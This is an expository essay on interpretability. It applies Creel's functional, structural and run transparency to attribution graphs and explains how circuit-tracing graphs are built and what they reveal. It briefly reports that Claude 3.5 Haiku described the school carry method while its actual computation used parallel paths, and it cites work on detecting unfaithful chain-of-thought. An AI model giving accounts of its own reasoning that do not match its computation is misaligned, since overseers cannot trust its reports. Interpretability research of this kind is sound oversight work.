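# Attribution graphs and run transparency: what explaining one prompt shows about a language model's algorithm

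## Background: Creel's three kinds of transparency and the parts of a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model took to reach its output on one prompt. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The method was still in use in 2026, when *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* built such graphs for selected steps of a model's written reasoning.

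One prompt in the 2025 papers was "calc: 36+59=", which the model correctly completes with 95. Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths from the two numbers to the answer. One path estimated the sum's rough size, using units that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 to activate a unit for sums near 92. Another path handled only the last digits, with a unit for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feeding into a unit for sums ending in 5. A third path worked at a precision between these two. The paths combined near the end of the computation to produce 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

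Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same parallel paths, so the reply was wrong about the model's computation. The researchers' explanation is that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do them by a separate process.

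Researchers therefore know a good deal about how the model produced 95 on this prompt, but they may not know how it adds in general. The model might recall the answer to 20+30 from memory, for example, and the graph for 36+59 would look the same whether or not it did. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in a certain context. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

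### Functional, structural and run transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel provides terms for distinguishing between knowing how a program ran once and knowing what it does in general. Creel writes about scientists who depend on programs that nobody can fully follow, such as a climate model assembled from many smaller models or a neural network that sorts particle collisions. She defines opacity as a lack of transparency and considers only opacity that troubles skilled people who have access to the system. This excludes opacity caused by trade secrets or by users' lack of training.

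Functional transparency is "knowledge of the algorithmic functioning of the whole". A person who has it knows the high-level logical rules by which the system turns a given input into an output, and so knows which algorithm the program carries out. An algorithm here is an abstract mathematical object, and a program is one concrete version of it. Two programs written in different languages, with differently arranged parts, can both carry out the school method of addition. So a person can know the algorithm without knowing how the parts of a particular program fit together.

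Creel uses the term "structural transparency" for knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm. It requires understanding how the code as written produces the result, which takes more than being able to read the code. In Creel's example from cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and discovered coding errors that their field hadn't known about. Before the comparison, they knew what the packages should compute but not how the code computed it.

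Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it actually ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel illustrates it with balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. Powerful cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip bits, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which corrupts the data. The output can then be wrong even if the algorithm is sound and the code implements it correctly. Someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would have trouble finding the error, because they would also need to know about the hardware and the stored data in that run. Experimenters protect the data with circuits that resist bit flips and can detect and repair those that occur.

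Input data can cause errors that are just as hard to see in the code. Some software uses a defendant's number of prior arrests to help predict whether they will reoffend. In a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the scores reflect that difference, and inspecting the code will not reveal it.

### Why one kind does not guarantee another

Creel holds that a person can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others. Two earlier accounts implied otherwise. In one of them, the philosopher Paul Humphreys thought that anyone who could break a climate model down into modular steps, each acceptable both individually and in combination, would obtain an explicit algorithm. Creel replies that such a breakdown is not enough. Tracing a program's path of execution is always possible, at least in principle, but someone who does so may still not understand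 how the steps interact to bring about the algorithm.

Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg asked instead for the ability to say how much each sub-model contributes to the successes and failures of the whole model. Creel objects by citing Ray Fair's model of elections, in which a strong economy returns the governing party to power. With this model, one can trace a successful prediction to one factor without explaining the process behind it.

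For 36+59, the important question is whether run transparency also provides functional transparency. Creel's closest example is a neural network that classifies images. Given an input image and the network's weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections), a person could trace the responses of thousands of neurons and predict the classification. They would still lack functional transparency, because they would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Creel also argues that one traced path cannot represent the whole program.

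The example does not settle what attribution graphs show about the algorithm. A graph is much more informative than a raw list of neuron responses, because many of its units have meanings that people can read and its links have measured strengths. Creel discusses climate models, image classifiers and diagnostic systems, so classifying an attribution graph as one of the three kinds of transparency means applying Creel's definitions to a new case. Dissociability is also a fairly modest claim. It means only that one kind of transparency does not guarantee another, which a single counterexample is enough to show. Creel accepts that increasing one kind will sometimes increase another, so knowledge of particular runs could be good evidence about the algorithm without amounting to knowledge of it.

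In a footnote, Creel compares functional transparency to the "representation and algorithm" level, and run transparency to the "hardware implementation" level, of the scheme David Marr developed to study vision and other information processing. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often state their aim in Marr's terms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside these networks, as a search at the algorithmic level for reusable circuits, which have systematic effects across many inputs when manipulated. By that standard, an explanation of a single prompt is only a step towards the goal.

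### The training algorithm and the learned algorithm

In another footnote, Creel notes that a machine learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the model or decision procedure that the system learns. Creel applies the term functional transparency to both and encourages others to draw finer distinctions where they help.

In language models, the training algorithm and the learned algorithm are very different. Engineers write the training algorithm and know it well. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error in predicting the next piece of a text. The model acquires the learned algorithm in this process, without anyone writing it. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the developers' summary of the two 2025 papers, models learn their own strategies during training, and these are inscrutable to the people who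 built the models. A full description of the training algorithm would not reveal whether Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59, because that depends on the learned algorithm.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) introduces the standard design, the transformer, to philosophers. The model first converts each text token into a vector, a list of numbers that holds general information about it. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. The running total at each text token's position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the total into a score for every possible next text token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

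Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention moves information between positions. If "water" and "fish" came earlier in the text, attention can bring information from them to the word "bank", and later layers will treat it as a riverbank. The MLP block works at one position at a time. It combines the information attention has brought there and adds associated facts stored in its weights, for example that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. On the prompt 36+59, attention brings information about both numbers to the equals sign, and the MLP blocks work out properties of their sum.

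An MLP block consists of neurons, simple units that each produce one number. Most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. The usual explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. This works because any given passage involves only a few of these concepts. Beckmann and Queloz treat superposition as a working hypothesis that may turn out false. Some neurons seem to represent a single concept, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the model may reserve these neurons for its most important or frequent concepts.

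To get around the problem, researchers train a second network that re-expresses the model's activity in terms of features. A feature is a unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) described features as patterns of neuron activations and presented evidence from small models that they are better units of analysis than single neurons. Researchers later studied a larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. The units in the account of 36+59 are also features. Not every feature has a clear meaning, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

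### General algorithmic claims

A general algorithmic claim is a claim that the model uses one stated procedure on every input in a stated domain. A person makes such a claim when they use the graph for 36+59 to describe how the model adds in general.

The claim must name a procedure because different procedures can give the same answers. The school method and the parallel paths both give 95. Even if the model added every pair of two-digit numbers correctly, that would not show which method it uses.

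A claim about a model's algorithm needs a stated domain, because otherwise nobody could say what would refute it. Suppose the model turned out to handle four-digit sums differently than claimed. A critic could call this a counterexample, and a defender could answer that the claim was only about small numbers. The domain also determines how much evidence the claim needs. If the domain contains only the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the claim adds nothing to a description of one run. A domain of all sums, of any length and in any wording, is too large for anyone to check one sum at a time.

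Ameisen and colleagues worked with a domain between these extremes: prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such prompts, few enough to run them all. The researchers plotted the activity of individual features at the equals sign for every prompt, so each plot completely describes when a feature is active within that domain. Elsewhere, researchers usually have to infer a feature's meaning from a sample of texts. Ameisen and colleagues report that they had mislabelled some of the addition features when they relied on such samples alone. For instance, they had taken the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5.

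A well-supported claim about these 10,000 prompts would give functional transparency for a small part of what the model does. The plots alone do not establish such a claim, because they show only when each feature is active. A general claim about the algorithm also requires that the features affect one another and the answer in the same way across sums.

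## How an attribution graph is made for one prompt

Some parts of the graph for 36+59 come from that prompt alone, which limits what we can learn from the graph about other sums. To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, substitute it for the model's MLP blocks, correct the result so that it matches the original model on the chosen prompt, measure the links between features, discard the weak links, and group the remaining features by hand. They train the transcoder once for each model but repeat every step from the correction onwards for each new prompt.

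### Training the cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder is a second network trained to imitate the original model's MLP blocks. It has as many layers as the model, and its units are called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

The encoder is the part that computes how active each feature is. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the activities $a^{\ell}$ of the features at that layer are

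$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ holds a set of weights for each feature. Multiplying these weights by the residual stream gives each feature a single number, its raw input. JumpReLU sets the raw input to zero if it falls below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so most features are inactive on any given text.

The decoder converts the activities into an estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of the MLP block's output:

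$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In words, the estimate for a layer is the sum of what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write to it.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder weights to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible. The reconstruction penalty is the squared difference between the estimate and the MLP block's true output $y^{\ell}$, added up over the layers:

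$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

The sparsity penalty discourages the transcoder from using many features at once:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\, \|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the overall size of the decoder weights of feature $i$. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active. The researchers choose the constants $\lambda$, which sets the importance of sparsity, and $c$, which sets how soon the penalty levels off.

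The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average text token. The researchers also trained transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers, the largest of which has 10 million features. The largest Haiku transcoder reconstructs MLP activity with a normalized error of 21.7%, and the largest one for the small model does so with an error of 11.5%.

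Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. Models often strengthen the same piece of information in one layer after another, and a transcoder trained separately on each layer represents every repetition with a new feature. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", such per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn. If the original model does this too, the cross-layer graph leaves it out.

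### Replacing the MLP blocks

The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's estimates in place of its MLP outputs. It can run on any prompt, and its attention works as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because it included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

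Errors build up as the replacement model runs. A poor estimate at one layer changes the residual stream that the next layer receives, and the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activity, which doesn't include these altered inputs. A replacement model that gives a different answer half the time can't be used to explain why the original gave its answer.

### The local replacement model

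The researchers remove this mismatch one prompt at a time. They run the original model on "calc: 36+59=" and record its internal activity. At every layer and position, they then add an error term to the transcoder's estimate, equal to the part of the MLP output that the estimate missed:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization denominators at their recorded values. An attention pattern is the set of proportions in which one position takes information from others. With the patterns frozen, the equals sign takes information from "36" and "59" in the recorded proportions even if the features change, although the information itself can still change. A normalization denominator is a number the model divides the residual stream by to keep its scale steady. It depends on everything in the stream, so without freezing, a change in one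 feature would slightly rescale the effects of all the others.

Freezing makes the direct effects between features linear. If a feature's activity doubles, its contribution to a later feature's raw input also doubles, and contributions from different features add up. The researchers can then unambiguously work out how much each cause contributed to a feature's activity.

The corrected model is called the local replacement model. On this prompt, its activity and output scores exactly match those of the original model. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is weak evidence that the transcoder has captured the model's method. The local replacement model would match exactly even if the transcoder had no active features, because the error terms would supply every MLP output.

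Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which uses a simple formula to match a function near one point. For example, the straight line $9 + 6(x - 3)$ approximates $x^2$ near $x = 3$. At $x = 3.1$ the line gives 9.6, close to the true value of 9.61. At $x = 10$ it gives 51, about half the true value of 100, so the match at 3 doesn't show how the function behaves at 10.

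The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activity on the one prompt it was built for. The researchers found that when they changed a feature's activity, the two models' responses diverged over successive layers. The match also isn't guaranteed on other prompts. Entering 41+27 into the model built for 36+59, for example, would use error terms and attention patterns from a different sum. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead that uses the same construction, describes the local replacement model as identical to the original only on the given input, since the error terms are specific to that input.

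### Measuring the links

The graph's nodes are the text tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes. The strength of the link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. If a source has an activity of 2 and its weight to the target is 3, the link has a strength of 6. The links arriving at a feature add up to its raw input, so they account for all of its activity. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the transcoder explains where they came from.

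The weight is itself a sum over all the routes by which the source can reach the target:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{enc,t}$$

The source feature's decoder weights determine what it writes at each layer $\ell$ between the two features. The matrix $J$ describes how that output travels through the residual stream and the frozen attention to the target feature, whose encoder weights determine how strongly it responds.

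### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers keep only the nodes and links that matter most for the output. They ignore the signs of the links and rescale those entering each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its rescaled links, so a path with links of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. If $A$ is the table of rescaled links, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

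$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

With the default settings, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then remove the weakest links between those nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

Ameisen and colleagues describe their cut-offs as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable. The choice affects both the graph's size and its completeness score, which measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from sources that remain in the graph and have an interpretation. On a prompt asking for the acronym of an invented security group, the default cut-off left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. A more lenient cut-off left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

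### Grouping features, and the graph for 36+59

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many of which have similar roles, so the researchers group features into supernodes. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalization. The researchers grouped them because only the initial D mattered for completing the acronym. On a prompt about computing, the differences among them might matter. The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that handled every case they needed, and they acknowledge that the process is subjective.

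In the graph for 36+59, features at the two numbers separately represent their final digits, exact values and rough sizes. On the rough-size path, a feature for "add something near 57" leads to one for "sum near 92". On the final-digit path, a feature for "add something ending in 9" leads to one for "sum ends in 5". These two paths and a third of intermediate precision all contribute to a feature for sums ending in 95 and to the output 95. The rough size and last digit are enough to identify the answer because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

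The features in the middle of these paths, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument for why the model needs them. When information about the two numbers first arrives at the equals sign, a feature's raw input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second, or $f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$. It follows that

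$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose a feature detected every sum equal to 5. Its raw input would be positive for 1+4 and for 2+3, so it would also have to be positive for 1+3 or 2+4, and the feature would respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step before it can represent the sum. Unlike the graph, this argument applies to every pair of numbers, but it doesn't determine which intermediate features the model uses.

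When the researchers suppressed supernodes in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, the results largely agreed with the graph. But the published diagram is incomplete because they deliberately left out features that are necessary but uninteresting, including ones for "this is a math problem". Those features could matter to someone asking when the model uses this method.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph for 36+59 shows that information moved from the numbers to the equals sign, but not why attention moved it there. This omission matters little for addition, because most of the interesting computation happens after the information arrives. It matters more for some other prompts, where most of the computation is choosing where to attend.

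One such prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong links from the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model produced "Sally" because the name appeared earlier. The model probably found the name by searching for a word that had followed "Aunt" before. The graph doesn't show that search because it takes place in the attention patterns, which the researchers had frozen.

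The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph traced this answer to a feature for text following "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that frozen attention makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases like these.

Error terms can also hide the important steps. In one case, a user asked in scrambled spelling for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases, including 36+59, come from that quarter.

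### General and prompt-bound ingredients

The weights are the same on every prompt, but the activities, frozen values and error terms come from one run. Which nodes remain after pruning, and how they are grouped into supernodes, also depends on what mattered in that run.

| Ingredient | Fixed for all prompts, or bound to one? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder weights | Fixed | Training the transcoder |
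| The original model's weights, including those for what attention copies | Fixed | Training the language model |
| Feature activities | Bound to one prompt | The encoder's response to this text |
| Attention patterns | Bound to one prompt | A recording of the original model's run |
| Normalization denominators | Bound to one prompt | A recording of the original model's run |
| Error terms | Bound to one prompt | What the transcoder missed in this run |
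| Nodes and links left after pruning | Bound to one prompt | Influence on this output, with a cut-off that researchers choose |
| Supernodes | Bound to one prompt | Researchers' judgement of the features' roles here |

A link combines a part that depends on the input with a part that does not. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, an earlier paper whose approach Ameisen and colleagues extended, had already separated circuits into these two kinds of terms. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the formula for the simplest case, in which two features interact directly at the same position. The link is then the source feature's activity on that input multiplied by the fixed match between the source's decoder and the target's encoder.

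Links between positions are less general than links within one position, because attention carries all the information between positions. In the graph for 36+59, the link from a final-digit feature at "59" to a feature at the equals sign depends entirely on the attention patterns of that run. The link from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "sum ends in 5" joins two features at the equals sign, so part of its weight is the same on every prompt. That part could support claims about other sums if the same features are active on them.

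### Changes to the method since March 2025

The basic procedure has spread widely. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for building graphs of openly available models, with an interface on the website Neuronpedia. Later that year, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and collaborators from five organizations reported that users had generated over 7,000 graphs on the site. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that handles both images and text. It still freezes attention and normalization, and describes the result as linear only around the given input.

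Several groups have tried to explain the attention patterns that the original graphs take as given. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, gives to a pair of positions. The head turns these scores into its attention pattern. In the standard design, the score is

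$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position doing the attending, $x_k$ is the stream at the position it might attend to, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of the head's weights. Since each stream is approximately a sum of features, the score breaks down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. The researchers also measure how much each head contributes to each link, so they can find the heads whose attention needs explaining.

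On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method supplied much of the missing explanation. Some heads connected the first "Aunt" to the "Sally" after it by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." Other heads, at the second "Aunt", attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers blocked these heads from reading the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features marking a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed the model's reply. Because of error nodes, the researchers still could not fully work out how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

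With this change, frozen attention no longer goes unexplained, although the explanation still covers only one prompt. It is also incomplete, because a head's attention to one position depends on the scores of all positions, and the method explains each score separately. To keep the number of routes between features manageable, Kamath and colleagues used features from the residual stream in place of a transcoder. Links through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and the researchers warn that these links could be highly specific to the prompt, so the new graphs may generalize less well.

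A team at Fudan University avoids that trade by adding a second set of trained features for the attention layers and keeping the transcoder for the MLP blocks. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers these graphs for a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, and lists the pairs of features that make an attention feature move information from one position to another. This too replaces an unexplained attention pattern with nodes that researchers can inspect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the language model itself to use sparser attention. That leaves fewer connections to interpret, but computing a graph still requires freezing attention, so the method removes none of the prompt-bound ingredients.

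Error terms arise because trained features only approximate the model's activity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid them by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, which need no reconstruction. They tested this on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must prefer "have" to "has". When they set all but about 200 neurons to their average activity, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. This is surprising because single neurons are commonly thought to be too mixed to be useful units. But the method still freezes attention and normalization. It also freezes part of each neuron's response at its value on the prompt, which is unnecessary with a transcoder. Like the error terms, these frozen values are specific to the prompt.

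Better transcoders reduce the error terms but don't eliminate them. The replacement score measures the share of influence from the prompt to the output that bypasses the error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder distribute its active features unevenly across layers, which raised this score by 0.04 on 100 prompts compared with a fixed number per layer. Matching the model's output more closely does not necessarily raise the score. When the collaborators of Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath trained a transcoder further to match the original model's predictions, the mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

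Other tools label supernodes automatically, a task that can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, have a language model describe each feature from example texts and then sort the descriptions into groups. They tested it on 100 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require an intermediate step, here Texas. The tool found a group for that step in 97 cases and cost around five cents per graph.

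This removes the manual work, but the groups still depend on the prompt. The language model receives the prompt and the likely outputs, with instructions to judge how fine the groups should be relative to that prompt. For the Dallas question, it might merge several southern states while keeping Texas separate. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) adds some outside evidence by grouping features according to how they respond to related prompts, but it does not change how the graph is calculated.

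Both tools still rely on pruning, which can remove the step a researcher wants to find. The tool of Patel and colleagues failed in three cases, and in one of them the pruned graph contained no feature for the intermediate step. They also tried it on arithmetic, and its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the computation.

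## The case that a graph explains one run only

Much of the information in the graph for 36+59 comes from a single run of the model, so one could treat the graph as an explanation of that run only. In Creel's terms, it would then give some run transparency but no functional transparency. To say how the model adds in general, researchers would need evidence from other runs or from the model's weights.

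Nobody seems to have argued in print that an attribution graph explains only one run. But Creel's paper contains most of the argument for this view, in a passage about two earlier definitions of transparency.

### The luck of the simplest path

Creel argues that the main obstacle to following a complex computation is its size, because checking every step of a long enough program would take more than a lifetime. This is a reply to Humphreys, who suggested that a process too fast and complex to follow would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel points out that even a simple calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet a person can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs.

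The computer scientist Zachary Lipton set a more practical standard. He called a model simulatable if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time.

Creel objects that both definitions concern the route from one input to one output. A large program may have a few routes that are easy to follow and many that are not. If following one route were enough, the transparency of the whole program would depend on "the luck of the simplest path". The easiest route might be one where the program immediately prints an error message, and someone who had traced only that route would know almost nothing about the program. Creel accepts that knowing a few routes is useful and that it is reasonable to speak of the transparency of a single prediction, but holds that this differs from the transparency of the whole model and that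 "one cannot stand in for the other".

The published attribution graphs come from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method worked well. These were presumably the prompts on which the model's computation was easiest to follow, so the graphs may not be representative of how the model handles other prompts.

### Two programs with the same trace

A small example shows how little a single trace can reveal. Each of these programs takes a whole number from 0 to 99 and returns its square:

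```
Program A
  if n < 10:  return small_table[n]
  otherwise:  return n * n

Program B
  if n < 10:  return small_table[n]
  otherwise:  return large_table[n]
```

The small table holds the squares of 0 to 9, and the large table holds the squares of 10 to 99. On input 4, both programs check whether 4 is less than 10, read entry 4 of the small table and return 16. The traces are identical, so nobody could tell from them which program had run. But the programs follow different algorithms, because Program A multiplies on the 90 inputs from 10 to 99, while Program B looks up those squares in the large table.

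A trace of input 12 would show A multiplying 12 by 12 and B reading 144 from the large table. Their answers alone would not distinguish them, because both programs are correct on every number from 0 to 99.

One run is still some evidence about the algorithm, because it can refute a claim about all inputs even though it can't establish one. The trace of input 4 rules out a program that multiplies on every input. Similarly, the graph for 36+59 counts against the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku always adds by the school method.

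The example also applies to language models, even though they run the same layers in the same order on every prompt. Their features can act much like branches in a program, because an inactive feature sends nothing to later features. An inactive feature also has no node in the graph. If Haiku has a feature for recalling the answer to 20+30, that feature could be inactive on 36+59, and the graph for 36+59 would not show it.

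### Adding up all the paths

If there were only 100 inputs, someone could trace all of them and tell A from B. Creel argues that requiring a trace of every input is still the wrong requirement. A program can have infinitely many possible inputs, and nobody could trace them all. Following every route, or knowing that you have, also requires knowing how the program is organized. Creel concludes that the more complete form of transparency is knowing how the program's parts relate to one another, which programmers sometimes record in an architecture diagram. Knowing this lets them predict how the program will handle a new input and find the source of unexpected behaviour.

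The argument is stronger for large domains than for small ones. A person with all 100 traces of Program A would almost certainly notice that it reads from a table for inputs up to 9 and multiplies from 10 onwards, but only by comparing the traces and stating a rule that covers them. They would have to do the same with 10,000 graphs, one for each prompt of the form "calc: a+b=". Someone who holds that a graph explains one run can accept that the full set would be excellent evidence about the algorithm, and still say that comparing the graphs is a further step, which no single graph contains.

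### Slices and logs

Software engineers draw a similar distinction when they look for the cause of a wrong value. A slice is the set of statements in a program that affect a chosen value. A static slice contains every statement that could affect the value on some input, and engineers can work it out from the program text. A dynamic slice contains only the statements that did affect the value in one execution.

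Suppose Program A also counts how many times people have used it. The static slice for the answer contains the test, the small table and the multiplication. The dynamic slice for input 4 contains only the test and the small table. Neither slice contains the line that updates the count, because the count doesn't affect the answer. The dynamic slice is shorter, which helps an engineer find out what went wrong on input 4, but it leaves out the multiplication, which distinguishes A from B.

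An attribution graph resembles a dynamic slice because it keeps what contributed to one output on one run and drops most of the rest. It also measures how much each feature contributed, whereas a slice only includes or excludes each statement. But the graph is less informative about control flow. The slice for input 4 includes the test because the test determined which line ran next. The nearest equivalent in a language model is attention's selection of where to take information from, and the standard graphs treat that selection as fixed and don't explain it.

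A static slice of a language model would not be very useful, because almost any weight could affect almost any output. Researchers therefore have a good reason to start with single prompts, even when they want to understand the general algorithm.

A complete log of the run would contain more than either a slice or a graph. For 36+59, it would list the activity of every neuron at every position, along with the attention patterns and the final scores. But the log alone would not provide run transparency, which Creel defines as knowledge, because nobody can take in that many numbers or tell from them how much each neuron contributed. The graph supplies much of this missing information.

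Researchers can calculate the graph from the log, the model's weights and the trained transcoder, without running the model again. To read the graph, however, they need to label its features, which they do by looking at other texts on which each feature is active. They know that one feature stands for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" only because they examined its activity on other sums. A labeled graph therefore depends on other runs. Those who say that the graph explains only one run must concede this, but they can reply that a label describes when a feature is active and does not establish what the feature does in those other runs.

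### The fit with Creel's definition

Run transparency covers the hardware and the input data as well as the program. A graph includes the input data, because the prompt's tokens are among its nodes, but it contains nothing about the hardware. Suppose a cosmic ray flipped a bit while an MLP block was computing its output for 36+59. If the researchers built the graph from a recording of that run, the fault would alter an error node, and nothing in the graph would distinguish it from an ordinary failure of the transcoder. If they reran the prompt to build the graph, the fault would probably not recur, and the graph would show no trace of it.

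The graph also stops at the scores for the candidate outputs. Software that runs a language model often chooses the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities computed from those scores. If the model gave 95 a probability of 97% and 94 a probability of 1%, the software would occasionally print 94. A graph could help explain why 94 had any probability, but not why the software chose it on that occasion.

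An attribution graph therefore gives only partial run transparency. Its omissions do not bring it closer to functional transparency, because knowing less about the hardware does not help a person understand the algorithm.

Creel's treatment of another tool, LIME, is harder to reconcile with the claim that a graph explains one run only. LIME explains a single classification by fitting a simple model to the classifier's decisions near the input. For a diagnosis of flu, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the main factors. Creel counts this as a type of functional transparency, because the list provides the parts of the algorithm used for that decision. If LIME's list qualifies, an attribution graph might seem to qualify too. One possible reply is that LIME describes a region of similar inputs, whereas a graph is exact only for the input it was built from.

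*Contextual Trust* (2023) applies Creel's three kinds of transparency to computer models more generally. It adds that in some settings a model's source code may be an acceptable description of its algorithm, so structural transparency would also provide functional transparency. This is plausible for a program that someone wrote, but less so for the algorithm a language model has learned.

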